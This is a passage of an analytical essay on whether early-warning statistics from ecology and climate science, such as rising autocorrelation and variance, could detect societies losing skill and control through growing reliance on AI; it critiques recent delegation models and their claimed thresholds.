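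Autocorrelation and variance rise when a population dies out by chance, even though its rate of recovery has not changed. A population far from its normal size is usually pulled back, so to die out by chance it has to fall quickly, through many losses in a row. During such a fall, successive measurements resemble each other and differ greatly from the usual level, which raises both autocorrelation and variance.

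Each of these populations was still likely to recover when the signal appeared, so their later extinction does not show that the signal was right. A manager who acted on it would mostly be reacting to populations in no unusual danger. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a later paper by the same researchers, adds that any unusually large chance deviation can produce the same pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

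This problem is hard to fix by cutting off the final fall before the analysis, because choosing where to cut requires knowing the system's stable state, which moves if a real threshold is approaching. Cutting too early also weakens genuine signals. Boettiger and Hastings had more success fitting a simple model of an approaching threshold to each run. It found no evidence of one in any of the 266 runs, though they warn that this method may not be immune to the bias either.

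False alarms can be systematic as well as random. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never have a critical transition. A longer record of such a system would only make the false alarm look more convincing.

Experiments with replicates avoid the selection bias because researchers analyse every case, whatever its outcome. The lake study by O'Brien and colleagues reduces the bias by including the 242 series without a transition. Historians rarely have such cases for comparison.

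### Past societies

The strongest evidence from human history comes from the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used timber from archaeological sites. Tree rings in a beam can show the exact year the tree was cut, so the number of trees cut each year gives a record of building activity over eight centuries.

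Building declined sharply five times between AD 500 and 1300, and in most cases people then adopted new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery. Scheffer and colleagues examined the growth phase before each decline and found that the autocorrelation of tree felling rose in four of the five. They compared the record with 1,000 surrogate series and estimated a probability of 0.0038 that such a set of rises would occur by chance. The variance of tree felling also increased.

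Bad harvests alone do not explain the declines. The researchers reconstructed how much of the region was suitable for growing maize each year and found several severe slumps that were not followed by a transformation. They suggest that people had become less attached to the existing way of life, so society took longer to settle after each shock. In their model, people tend to copy the attitudes of those around them, which produces two stable states and hysteresis.

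The worrying exception is the most drastic of the five changes, which the indicators showed no clear trend before. In the late 13th century, building stopped for the last time and the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. The record for that period is short and noisy, so there may have been a signal that nobody can now detect. Scheffer and colleagues also consider this change different in kind, since a severe downturn in the climate accompanied it.

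The selection bias affects this study because every period in it ended in a transformation. The surrogates show that the rises are unlikely to be due to noise, but not how often autocorrelation rose for decades in a society that then carried on as before. Scheffer and colleagues limited one part of the bias by stopping each analysis when building began to decline, which excludes most of the final fall. But they also divided the last period into an early and a late part because the two looked different, so the count of four out of five depends partly on that decision.

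Tree felling is also an indirect measure of how people felt about their society. The team had no record of attitudes and assumed that insecurity and unrest would affect building in some way. Anyone using employment or court statistics to detect a loss of human control would have to defend a similar assumption.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, another study of the same region, compared how much settlements varied in size at Mesa Verde, where society broke up amid violence, and at Zuni, where it changed more peacefully. The variance rose markedly before both transformations. It was larger at Mesa Verde, but two cases are too few to show whether this difference would help to distinguish a disaster from an ordinary reform. That distinction is essential for AI, because many institutions will go through large changes that leave people in control.

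### The forecast for the Atlantic circulation

The Pueblo researchers applied the indicators to past events whose outcome they already knew. Scientists have also used these indicators to forecast a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, but that collapse may or may not happen.

In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used North Atlantic sea surface temperatures since 1870 instead. Both variance and autocorrelation had increased. The Ditlevsens assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that its driver was changing at a steady rate. They then extended the trend to the threshold and estimated that the collapse would come around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

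Maya Ben-Yami and co-authors replied in 2024 with *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They argue that this method can't give a reliable date even if a threshold exists. It depends on assumptions about the future behaviour of the driver and the system, and temperatures in one part of the ocean may not represent the circulation as a whole. The old data are also a problem because ships took few measurements in the 19th century and many more later, and filling the gaps can distort the variance.

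Applying the same method to other temperature records and other proxies for the circulation gave estimated dates from 2050 to 8065. The original 70-year range covers the statistical uncertainty if the assumptions are right, but the choice of data and assumptions affects the estimate far more.

As of 2026, it is too early to judge the forecast, because the range of years it gave began only last year. Climate models have not settled whether it is right either. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), Jonathan Baker and co-authors found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all 34 models they examined, and they consider a collapse this century unlikely. Sybren Drijfhout and co-authors (2025) found that in simulations continuing past 2100, the northern part of the circulation shut down in the high-emission runs. The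 two results are compatible, since they cover different periods and define a collapse differently.

This dispute is a warning for anyone who wants to estimate when humans lose control of AI. Oceanographers agree on what the circulation is, have a physical theory of it, and can compare a temperature record with direct measurements made since 2004. Researchers studying control over AI have no agreed measure of it, and agencies will probably change how they record their work as they adopt AI. A date calculated from those records could easily reflect the change in record-keeping rather than a loss of control.

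### Where the signals worked

The main difference between the successes and the failures is how much the researchers knew about the system.

| System | Did researchers control the driver? | Comparison with stable cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lake, bass added | yes | one untouched lake | signals over a year before the change was complete |
| Peter Lake, nutrients added | yes | one untouched lake | warning in time to reverse the bloom |
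| Drones | yes | flights without damage | clear effect at 15% damage, weaker at 10% |
| Nine monitored lakes | no | 242 series without a transition | mostly close to guessing |
| Honey bee colonies | no | surviving colonies | no actionable warning |
| Pueblo societies | no | none | rise before four of five declines |
| Atlantic circulation | no | none | outcome unknown |

No study of a system that researchers left alone has clearly shown the signals working in a comparison with stable cases. The Pueblo result is positive, but the study had no stable cases to compare it with. The studies of monitored lakes and bees did include stable cases, and their results were negative. This doesn't prove that the signals fail outside experiments, because the lakes and hives may not have been approaching the right kind of threshold. But the best evidence for the signals comes from experiments, where conditions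 differ from those in which a government would use them.

The successful tests also had much more data. The drone study used 500 measurements per second from a machine that responds within fractions of a second. In Peter Lake, sensors measured the algae every five minutes throughout the 2015 season, and the researchers updated their warning test daily. The typical monitored lake provided only 17 yearly averages. A ministry that publishes one figure a year about its work would have similarly sparse data, even if it kept perfect records.

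The researchers also chose variables close to the failing process, such as rotor speeds and algal pigments. For an agency that relies on AI, the equivalent might be the hours staff spend correcting AI output. National income or public satisfaction would be much further from the process.

A single organisation could reproduce several of these conditions. A bank with 50 branches could introduce AI in some and keep others as a reference, record daily how fast each recovers from disruptions, and stop the expansion if the two groups diverged. The comparison would become less useful if the reference branches came to depend on AI through shared suppliers or newly trained staff. A whole country would be harder to test this way, because there is no matching country without AI to compare it with and the same AI systems spread across borders.

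Quick action was also necessary. Even an accurate warning two weeks ahead, like the one in Peter Lake, would be useless to a bank that needs two years to rehire and train its staff.

The experimenters also had good reason to expect a sudden change if they pushed far enough, and they used the signals to track its approach. The drone team had seen the failure at 30% damage before collecting their main data, and the lake teams relied on decades of research into food webs and algal blooms. In the monitored lakes, where nobody knew what kind of change, if any, was coming, the same indicators could not reliably distinguish a critical transition from another kind of change or from no change.

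## Points of no return that arrive without slowing down

In the experiments on lakes and drones, a gradual change weakened the system's recovery before the system failed. Other systems fail while they still recover quickly, so anyone who watches only for slower recovery will get no warning.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways for a system to tip. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, the driver crosses a threshold at which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable. In *noise-induced tipping*, random shocks push the system out of a stable state that still exists. In *rate-induced tipping*, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. A real failure can combine all three, but the theory of critical slowing down covers only the approach to a bifurcation.

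### Shocks that cross the boundary

In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ with r at 0, the upper state has a recovery rate of 2 and lies one unit from the basin boundary. Shocks that would move x by about 0.1 in a typical time unit, as in the earlier example, would practically never push it across the boundary. With shocks of 0.3, x crosses to the lower state after roughly 1,000 time units on average, and with shocks of 0.4, after roughly 100.

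The driver stays fixed in all of these cases, and the recovery rate is still 2. Because stronger shocks hardly change the autocorrelation, analysts who wait for both variance and autocorrelation to rise would dismiss a tenfold increase in the danger. For human control over AI, such a shock might be a war in which a government hands decisions over to AI within weeks, when it would normally debate them for years.

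When chance shocks push a system into collapse, any signal during the final escape from its stable state leaves very little time to respond. If L is the distance to the boundary and σ the strength of the shocks, the waiting time before the escape grows as exp(L²/σ²), but the duration of the escape grows only as log(L/σ). The system may stay near its stable state for centuries and then leave it about as quickly as it would normally recover from the same distance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* therefore rejects the ecologist John Drake's suggestion that managers could forecast chance collapses from the rising variance and autocorrelation that Boettiger and Hastings had found to precede them.

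The best-studied candidates in nature are the Dansgaard–Oeschger events of the last ice age, which are recorded in Greenland's ice. Cold periods repeatedly ended in rapid warming, and the milder periods that followed ended in rapid cooling. Researchers disagree about whether warning signals came before the warmings. According to *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen showed in 2010 that such signals are very hard to find in the ice. The 2015 paper concludes that random fluctuations partly caused the warmings. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues found weak signals when they combined all the events, and considered a threshold the most likely explanation.

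Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, directly measured how the climate recovered from large volcanic eruptions, which cool it temporarily. He sorted 746 eruptions by how early or late they came in their cold or mild period, then averaged the response in eight records from one ice core, including indicators of temperature and dust. Before the warmings, the response was the same early and late in the cold periods. Before the coolings, three of the eight records showed a stronger response that lasted about two years longer.

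The climate seems to have left its cold state without slowing down first. Shocks are one possible reason, since some of the eruptions may have triggered warmings. But other evidence suggests that the warmings were predictable well in advance, so Lohmann does not conclude that they were purely random. He also mentions rate-induced tipping as a possibility.

### A driver that moves too fast

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with the equation

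dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where λ is the driver and μ is a constant. If μ is 1, the stable state is at x = −λ − 1 and the basin boundary at x = −λ + 1. When λ rises, both move down together, always 2 units apart. The recovery rate is 2 at every value of λ, so there is no threshold to cross.

Suppose λ rises steadily at speed v. The system follows the moving stable state with a lag. Estimating this lag as v divided by the recovery rate suggests that the system can keep up until v reaches 4. The true limit is 1, because the pull towards the stable state weakens as the system falls behind. At v = 1.1, the basin boundary overtakes the system after about 8 time units. If λ stops rising before then, the system recovers completely. At v = 2, the boundary overtakes the system after only about 1.6 time units.

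Someone who paused the driver at any stage and gave the system a small push would measure the same recovery rate of 2. Warning comes only when v itself rises gradually, because recovery around the moving path then slows, to a rate of 1 at v = 0.75. A driver that is fast from the start produces no such trend.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, analyse a more realistic case, though it is still a model. Herbivores thrive if the growth rate of their food plants rises slowly, but die out if it rises too fast. Rabbits, for example, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators and cannot graze plants that have grown too tall. Once the plants outgrow the herbivores, the herbivores graze less and the plants grow taller still. A stable state with herbivores exists throughout the change, but it shifts too fast for the population to keep up.

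Similarly, a profession might adapt to any level of AI capability if it had a generation to do so, but lose its skills if the same change took five years. The safe level of capability would then depend on how fast capability rose, so it couldn't be set as a single number.

Reversing the driver may not help either. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek identify points of no return after which reversal can't prevent the collapse. They also find cases of "return tipping", in which the reversal itself causes a collapse that would otherwise not have happened. This is a reason to be careful about suddenly withdrawing AI from services that have come to depend on it.

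### Rising costs and very slow shifts

If reversal gets harder each year but no stable state is weakening, recovery from disturbances doesn't slow down. A hospital that relies completely on AI for scheduling may recover from a software failure within an hour, faster than its human schedulers ever did, even as going back to human schedulers keeps getting harder. The climate calculation by Van Zalinge and colleagues includes a case of this type, since even their model with a single stable temperature had a point of no return. The only warning in such cases comes from estimating how hard reversal would be.

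Terry Hughes and co-authors argue in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* (2013) that many ecosystems change slowly and smoothly after passing a threshold, which makes the change easy to miss or deny. The delay also gives people "borrowed time" to return to safer conditions. They see the main difficulty as social, because enough people have to be convinced to act before that time runs out.

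Suppose the normal recovery time of 0.5 units in the equation with two stable states represents 20 years. After the sudden drop of r to −0.45, x takes 7.2 units, or almost 290 years, to reach the basin boundary. In the slowest part of the fall, x declines by about 0.07 of a total of more than 2 during a 40-year career. Before the drop, 40 years of data would have covered only two recovery times, too few to establish what normal recovery looked like.

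Real ecosystems can change this slowly. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2013), in an article on related work by Hughes and others, notes that even a 40-year career might be too short to observe many regional and planetary changes. When the last ice age ended, vegetation took millennia to respond. The review *Time lags in environmental governance* cites an analysis of Europe in which the share of extinct and threatened species typically lagged economic activity by about a century. Anyone who had compared that activity with the number of species lost so far would have underestimated the damage.

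The same lag can make a remedy look better or worse than it is. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, a modelling study, advises caution in setting safe limits from recent observations and in judging an intervention by the recovery that soon follows. If a ministry stops training staff, the service may still run well for twenty years, until the last trained generation retires. Its performance during those years would be little evidence of whether the decision was safe.

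### Slowing down without a point of no return

Recovery also slows during some smooth declines, as in the earlier equation without hysteresis, so treating every slowdown as a sign of irreversible change is the opposite mistake.

Recovery can easily slow down even when no point of no return is near. Suppose an office receives 100 cases a week and can handle 110, so a backlog of 50 takes 5 weeks to clear. If capacity falls to 105, the same backlog takes 10 weeks, and at 101 it takes 50. Recovery slows towards a standstill as capacity approaches 100. But as long as qualified people are still available, there is no second stable state, and hiring a few of them brings the clearing time back to 5 weeks. The slowdown is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that the chance to act is about to disappear.

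### Too few measurements

Many statistics on employment, education and public administration appear once a year, so a decade gives ten points, and the usual window of half the record would contain five. An autocorrelation of 0.40 estimated from five points has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is almost useless. The decade would also give only six windows, and consecutive windows would share four of their five points.

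AI changes a great deal between one annual statistic and the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. At these rates, task length grows 8 to 17 times in a year. Delegation may grow more slowly, because organisations need time to adopt new systems, but it may not stay slow enough to track with annual data.

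More frequent measurements alone wouldn't be enough, because the theory also assumes that the driver drifts much more slowly than the system recovers. Ashwin and colleagues see no general reason for this to be true, and add that the speed of drift is hard to define. In the drone experiments of van Beers and colleagues, the damage did not change during a window of 300 measurements, which lasted 0.6 seconds, but a window of 300 annual statistics would last three centuries.

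### Decline hidden by active management

People who manage an institution try to keep its results steady. If they succeed, the results contain little information about how close the institution is to failure.

Suppose an institution's own recovery rate gradually falls from 2 to 0.5, and its managers add 1.5 by responding more strongly to every setback. The total is still 2, so the autocorrelation of the results stays at 0.14 and their variance does not change. But the managers' effort, which was zero at first, now varies with every shock. If they run out of money or staff, the recovery rate drops to 0.5 at once, and anyone looking only at the results would see a sudden failure.

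Van Beers and colleagues suggest measuring the controller's output, which is also the input to the controlled system, as they did with their drones' rotor speeds. They compare the problem to the January 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya Air flight. Investigators concluded that faults had built up in the aircraft and that its control systems had overcompensated and reacted late.

In an office that uses AI, the corresponding variables are overtime, corrections to AI output and emergency use of outside staff. Suppose an agency keeps its error rate at 1% for three years, while the time its experts spend on corrections rises from 100 to 200 and then 400 hours a month. If the experts have only 500 hours a month available, the error rate will probably rise soon. The remaining 100 hours are a better guide to the danger than the error rate or its autocorrelation. But agencies often record results more carefully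 than effort, and unpaid overtime may not be recorded at all.

### No precedents, and people who react

No society has yet lost control to AI, so there are no past cases on which to calibrate an alarm. Data from ordinary years can show how often an alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, as long as those years really were ordinary, but not how many collapses the alarm would miss.

Lakes and financial crises can suggest which warning signs to look for, but the signs may be different in a new kind of system. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, argues that choosing the best signal for such a system requires additional information about it. In some cases, the warning may even be a fall in variance rather than the familiar rise.

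People, unlike lakes, also react to warnings. If a government publishes a warning, restricts AI and then sees no collapse, it is hard to tell whether the policy worked or the warning was false. The Peter Lake experiment had a third lake for comparison, which bloomed because nutrients were still being added, but a country has no such comparison.

A warning can also bring about what it predicts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A warning that human accountants will soon be unable to replace AI might persuade students not to become accountants. Companies that expect restrictions might hurry to deploy AI before the rules take effect. Officials may also improve the published indicator without improving the institution, for instance by moving old cases out of the backlog. Keeping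 the indicator secret would reduce these reactions, but then the public couldn't check the warning or press for action.

### Faster samples, more units and deliberate disturbances

Defenders of the signals can reply that better data would solve many of these problems. Digital systems already record some work by the minute, so nobody has to wait for annual statistics on that work.

This helps less than it seems to. Suppose a public service has a recovery rate of 1 per year, so it makes up about two thirds of any setback within a year. The table gives rough standard errors for an estimate of that rate, assuming the service's normal level is known.

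| Data | Standard error of the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| One national service, yearly figures for 10 years | 0.8 |
| One national service, daily figures for 10 years | 0.45 |
| 200 independent local services, daily figures for 1 year | 0.1 |
| The same 200 services, with estimation errors correlated at 0.1 | 0.46 |

Daily figures nearly halve the error, but hourly figures would hardly reduce it further, because ten years contain only about ten recovery times, however often someone takes measurements. Faster sampling is most useful for processes that recover quickly, such as a call centre that clears its queue in hours. It is uncertain whether these fast processes also reveal the condition of slower ones, such as professional training.

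Watching many small units is more promising. Two hundred local services provide more information in one year than a national service does in ten, and some of them will fail, providing precedents that a country lacks. But most of this advantage disappears if their errors are even slightly correlated, as they might be if all 200 use the same AI supplier. Local recoveries may also make the whole country look safer than it is, because a local service that fails can borrow staff from its neighbours, which is impossible if every service fails at once.

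Disturbing the system on purpose avoids another weakness of the statistics. Lohmann found that variance rose before both the warmings and the coolings in almost all of his records, although the response to eruptions changed only before the coolings. Part of the rise may have come from snow layers, which generally grew thicker during the cold periods and could have raised the variance by up to 8% without any change in the climate's stability. The average response to many similar disturbances is much less sensitive to such changes. However, measuring it required hundreds of eruptions, and five of the eight records showed no slowing even before the coolings.

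A direct test also can't reveal a danger that leaves the recovery rate unchanged. A small push gives the same result whether large shocks are rare or common, and it doesn't measure how hard reversal would be. If the driver is paused during the test, the result won't show whether the system can keep up once the driver moves again. A larger disturbance, such as a week of work without AI, comes closer to testing reversal. It would have to last long enough to exhaust overtime and other temporary help; otherwise it would measure how well people cope with an interruption.

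## Models of a threshold in human reliance on AI

To locate a threshold, researchers need a model of how people come to rely on AI, because a disturbance test only shows how well a service copes today. Two teams published such models in 2026. Both build on the same feedback loop, in which people who delegate a task get less practice at it, lose skill, and then have more reason to delegate.

### One learner and one AI

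Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a long run of similar tasks, such as a student solving equations. The person's skill is s, the share of tasks they delegate is p, and the AI's skill is a. All three lie between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − cps]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

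In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) is learning, which comes only from tasks the person does alone and slows as they approach mastery. The term cps is forgetting, which grows with delegation, and c sets its strength. In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the average error in the person's own work and (1 − a)² is the average error in the AI's. Delegation therefore grows whenever the AI's average error is smaller, at a speed that depends on k. The person responds only to results and ignores how delegation affects their skill.

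This system has two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything.

Forgetting leads to two separate outcomes only when people adjust how much they delegate in response to the results they see. If c is 2 and an employer fixes delegation at 30%, skill settles at 0.54 from any starting point above zero. At 50% delegation, it settles at 0.33, but lowering delegation again reverses the loss along the same path.

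Between the two outcomes is a *saddle*, a point of balance that resembles a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest at the pass, and any other ball ends up in one of the two valleys. The ridge is the basin boundary. At the saddle, neither skill nor delegation changes. Delegation is constant when s = a, because the person and the AI then make equal errors. Skill is constant when learning equals forgetting, so with c = 2

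(1 − p)(1 − a) = 2pa, which gives p = (1 − a)/(1 + a)

When the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle is at a delegation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so a learner as good as the AI can safely delegate almost a third of their tasks. When the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle is at 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, so a learner who matches it can safely delegate only about a tenth. Less skilled learners can safely delegate less, because the boundary falls as the learner's skill falls.

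Suppose a learner starts with a skill of 0.4, the AI's skill is 0.5 and k is 3. In a numerical solution, the learner reaches full skill if they start by delegating 20% of their tasks and loses all skill if they start at 30%. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the learner loses all skill in both cases. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never raises the boundary, and that for every combination of skill and delegation, some level of AI skill puts that combination on the boundary. The dangerous level of AI skill in this model therefore depends on the learner's starting skill and delegation.

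### Better results on the way to lasting skill loss

The table tracks the learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8. The error is the average over all the learner's tasks, including the delegated ones.

| Time | Unaided skill | Delegation | Error with AI | Error of the same learner without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
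| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The results improve throughout, even though the learner was in the basin of lasting skill loss from the start. A teacher who graded only the finished work would see steady progress. Comparing it with the work of someone who never used AI would not help much, because the two are similar for about the first 5 time units, and by the time the gap is clear, the learner has lost most of their skill.

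Huang and Vishnoi prove that any learner who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse with it than they would have without it, even if they end up with full skill. In their simulations, this reversal can come much later when the AI is more capable, so a better AI both widens the range of starting points that lead to skill loss and keeps the loss from showing for longer.

The change is less well hidden when the AI is weaker. With an AI skill of 0.5 and the same starting conditions, the error falls from 0.33 to 0.29, rises to 0.31, then settles at 0.25. Someone watching closely might notice the temporary rise, but the error stays below its starting value.

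Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore propose tracking unaided performance separately from joint performance. Their "human cognitive drift rate" is the change in a person's score on tests without AI, divided by the time between the tests. In the table, the drift rate between times 1 and 3 is (0.26 − 0.40)/2, or −0.07 per time unit. The error with AI more than halves over the same period, so only the drift rate would give an alarm.

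### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a whole population. H is human capability, D is delegation and K is the capability of AI, again on scales from 0 to 1. If everyone delegates the same share of tasks, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation is close to Huang and Vishnoi's. People learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε lets people start learning again from nothing, for example through schools. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people and through social pressure of strength δ. In the main simulations, α is 0.05, β is 0.03, γ and δ are both 0.5, and ε is 0.01.

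Social pressure can lead people to delegate more tasks to an AI even when they are better at those tasks themselves. In the model, for example, delegation grows when AI capability (K) is 0.85, human capability (H) is 0.9 and people already delegate 20% of tasks.

The model again has two stable states, one with full capability and no delegation and the other with no capability and full delegation. In the equations, the first state disappears only when K reaches 1, but human capability fell sharply at lower values of K when Park and colleagues simulated 100 individuals over 200 steps. The simulation included small random changes in each person's skill and delegation and a 5% chance at every step that AI would be unavailable. They ran it 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average human capability at the end was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but only 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and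 0.045 at 0.95. The fall was steepest near K = 0.85, where a rise of 0.01 in K lowered capability by about 0.12.

The paper attributes the difference between 0.85 and 1 to chance, which can push people across the basin boundary while the good state still exists. The boundary does move closer to that state as AI improves. With the baseline values, the saddle moves from a capability of 0.77 and a delegation of 0.27 at K = 0.5 to 0.94 and 0.09 at K = 0.85, where a small disturbance is enough to push people across.

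The value of 0.85 may partly reflect where the simulation began, as well as chance. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. In the printed equations, that starting point is already on the skill-loss side of the boundary at K = 0.85, so the population would lose its skills even without random changes. It is unclear how much this matters, because the simulations also depend on "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do, which the printed equations omit.

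When Park and colleagues varied the main parameters one at a time, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92, so the result does not depend on one particular parameter value. They note that these ranges come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values. Because every run used the same equations, the test cannot show that the equations have the right form.

### How much slowing down would show

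Park and colleagues suggest watching skill measurements for critical slowing down as AI approaches the threshold. Their equations can be used to check how strong that signal would be. Near the good state, a small increase in delegation decays at the rate γ(1 − K), and skill recovers from a small loss at a rate of about α, which is 0.05 regardless of K.

| AI capability K | Recovery rate of delegation | Recovery time of delegation, in steps | Lag-1 autocorrelation of delegation | Recovery time of skill, in steps |
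|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 13 | 0.93 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.98 | 20 |

In these equations, delegation would recover more than three times as slowly at K = 0.85 as at 0.50. This slowing is a signal that builds steadily, unlike the late rise near a fold. But skill would recover at the same speed as before, so anyone who followed the suggestion and watched only skill tests would see almost no sign of the slowing. A manager would have to track how quickly people give up a temporary increase in AI use, such as extra use during a staff shortage.

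In Huang and Vishnoi's model, too, the slowing appears in delegation. With k = 3, delegation's recovery rate near the good state falls from 0.75 at an AI skill of 0.5 to 0.12 at 0.8. A skill gap of 0.1 takes about 10 time units to halve at both levels of AI skill.

Even the signal in delegation would take a long time to confirm. With one measurement per step, separating an autocorrelation of 0.78 from one of 0.93 by two standard errors takes nearly 100 measurements in each of two periods, which is almost the full length of the simulation.

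AI capability would also have to rise slowly in the meantime. Park and colleagues estimate that K rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, the next generation of OpenAI's models. Under their equations, the recovery rate of delegation would have dropped from about 0.22 to 0.07 in that one step, with no gradual trend to detect.

The calculation also assumes that society is near the good state, where people delegate almost nothing, but many people already use AI every day. Neither basic model has a stable state in which people delegate half their tasks and keep most of their skill. If a society seems to have settled there, either it is moving slowly towards one of the extremes or the models are wrong about it.

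### How lasting the dependent state is

Park and colleagues call the state with no capability and full delegation near-absorbing, meaning a society can leave it only extremely slowly. If people gave up AI completely, capability would start to grow at αε, or 0.0005 per step. From this they conclude that capability would take about 2,000 steps to return to 0.5, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

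The paper's equation does not support these figures. The recovery time of 2,000 is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), which treats learning as if it stayed at its initial speed. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. With no AI use, skill takes about 92 steps to rise from 0 to 0.5. Under full delegation, a fall from 0.8 to 0.05 also takes about 92 steps, so recovery is roughly as fast as the loss. Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time. Elsewhere in the paper, a test of different values of ε gives recovery times of 28 to 78 time units, which also contradicts the 2,000.

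The same is true of Huang and Vishnoi's learner. After 10 time units with the better AI, the learner's skill is 0.06. If someone then takes the AI away, skill returns to its original 0.4 in about 3 time units.

In both models, the loss lasts because AI remains available. A person with little skill gets better results from AI, so they keep delegating and never get the practice that would make them independent. If Huang and Vishnoi's learner gets the AI back at a skill of 0.4 and again delegates 30% of tasks, the decline repeats. The dependent state is therefore a point of no return if nobody can make people practise without AI for long enough, or if they would not accept the worse results in the meantime. Neither model includes how hard that would be. The equations account for the possibility that nobody is left to teach only through the value of ε.

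Park and colleagues simulated a milder measure that requires people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. All these runs used K = 0.9, which is above the threshold.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| none required | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's abstract correctly reports that the 20% case ended with 92% more capability than the baseline. But people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their capability, and their final level of 0.305 is barely above the 0.3 that the paper uses to mark collapse. In this model, one AI-free day a week slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. A perfectly reliable AI is the worst case for human skill, because people never have to manage without it. Unplanned interruptions help about as much as the AI-free day, and making AI unavailable in a random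 25% of steps raised final capability from 0.127 to 0.346.

### The evidence for a threshold

Park and colleagues acknowledge their model's main weakness, writing that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold, and that 0.85 is a "model-derived hypothesis". The evidence for the decay rates is also thin. For each of four fields, including school mathematics and endoscopy, they took one measured decline in unaided performance and chose the rate that reproduces it. Some rate will always match a single measurement, so these fits could not have failed. The rates are also hard to compare because their units differ. Park and colleagues describe a range from 0.047 to 0.002, a factor of about 25, but the first figure is per session and the second is per month. Converted to the same unit, the weekly rate for endoscopy alone is more than 40 times the monthly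 rate for pilots.

The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international programme that tests 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues took scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 and used the spread of the internet in each country as a measure of delegation. Their model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with three parameters. Two simpler models explain 96.1% and 98.1%, but they have 16 and 30 parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, lower scores are better, and the new model scores 521 against 547 and 541 for the other two.

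The new model's count of three parameters is doubtful, because three shared numbers cannot generate 15 different curves unless each country also has its own starting value. The simpler models' counts include these starting values. Including them in the new model's count would add 15 parameters and raise its score by about 69, to 590, which would put it last. Much of the close fit probably also reflects lasting differences between high-scoring and low-scoring countries, which have little to do with forgetting.

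Internet use is a poor measure of delegation. A pupil may use a smartphone to look up a method, watch a lesson or play games. The average score for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, including 17 points between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use, but they accept that the data can't establish a cause. Pupils took the last tests before they had wide access to AI chatbots.

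More importantly, the PISA test could not have revealed a threshold even with perfect data. It takes delegation from the internet figures and uses only the equation for capability, but the threshold depends on the second equation, in which lost skill leads to more delegation. Huang and Vishnoi show that their similar model has only one stable state when delegation is fixed from outside. The school scores therefore test whether technology use goes with lower skill, which could be true without a threshold.

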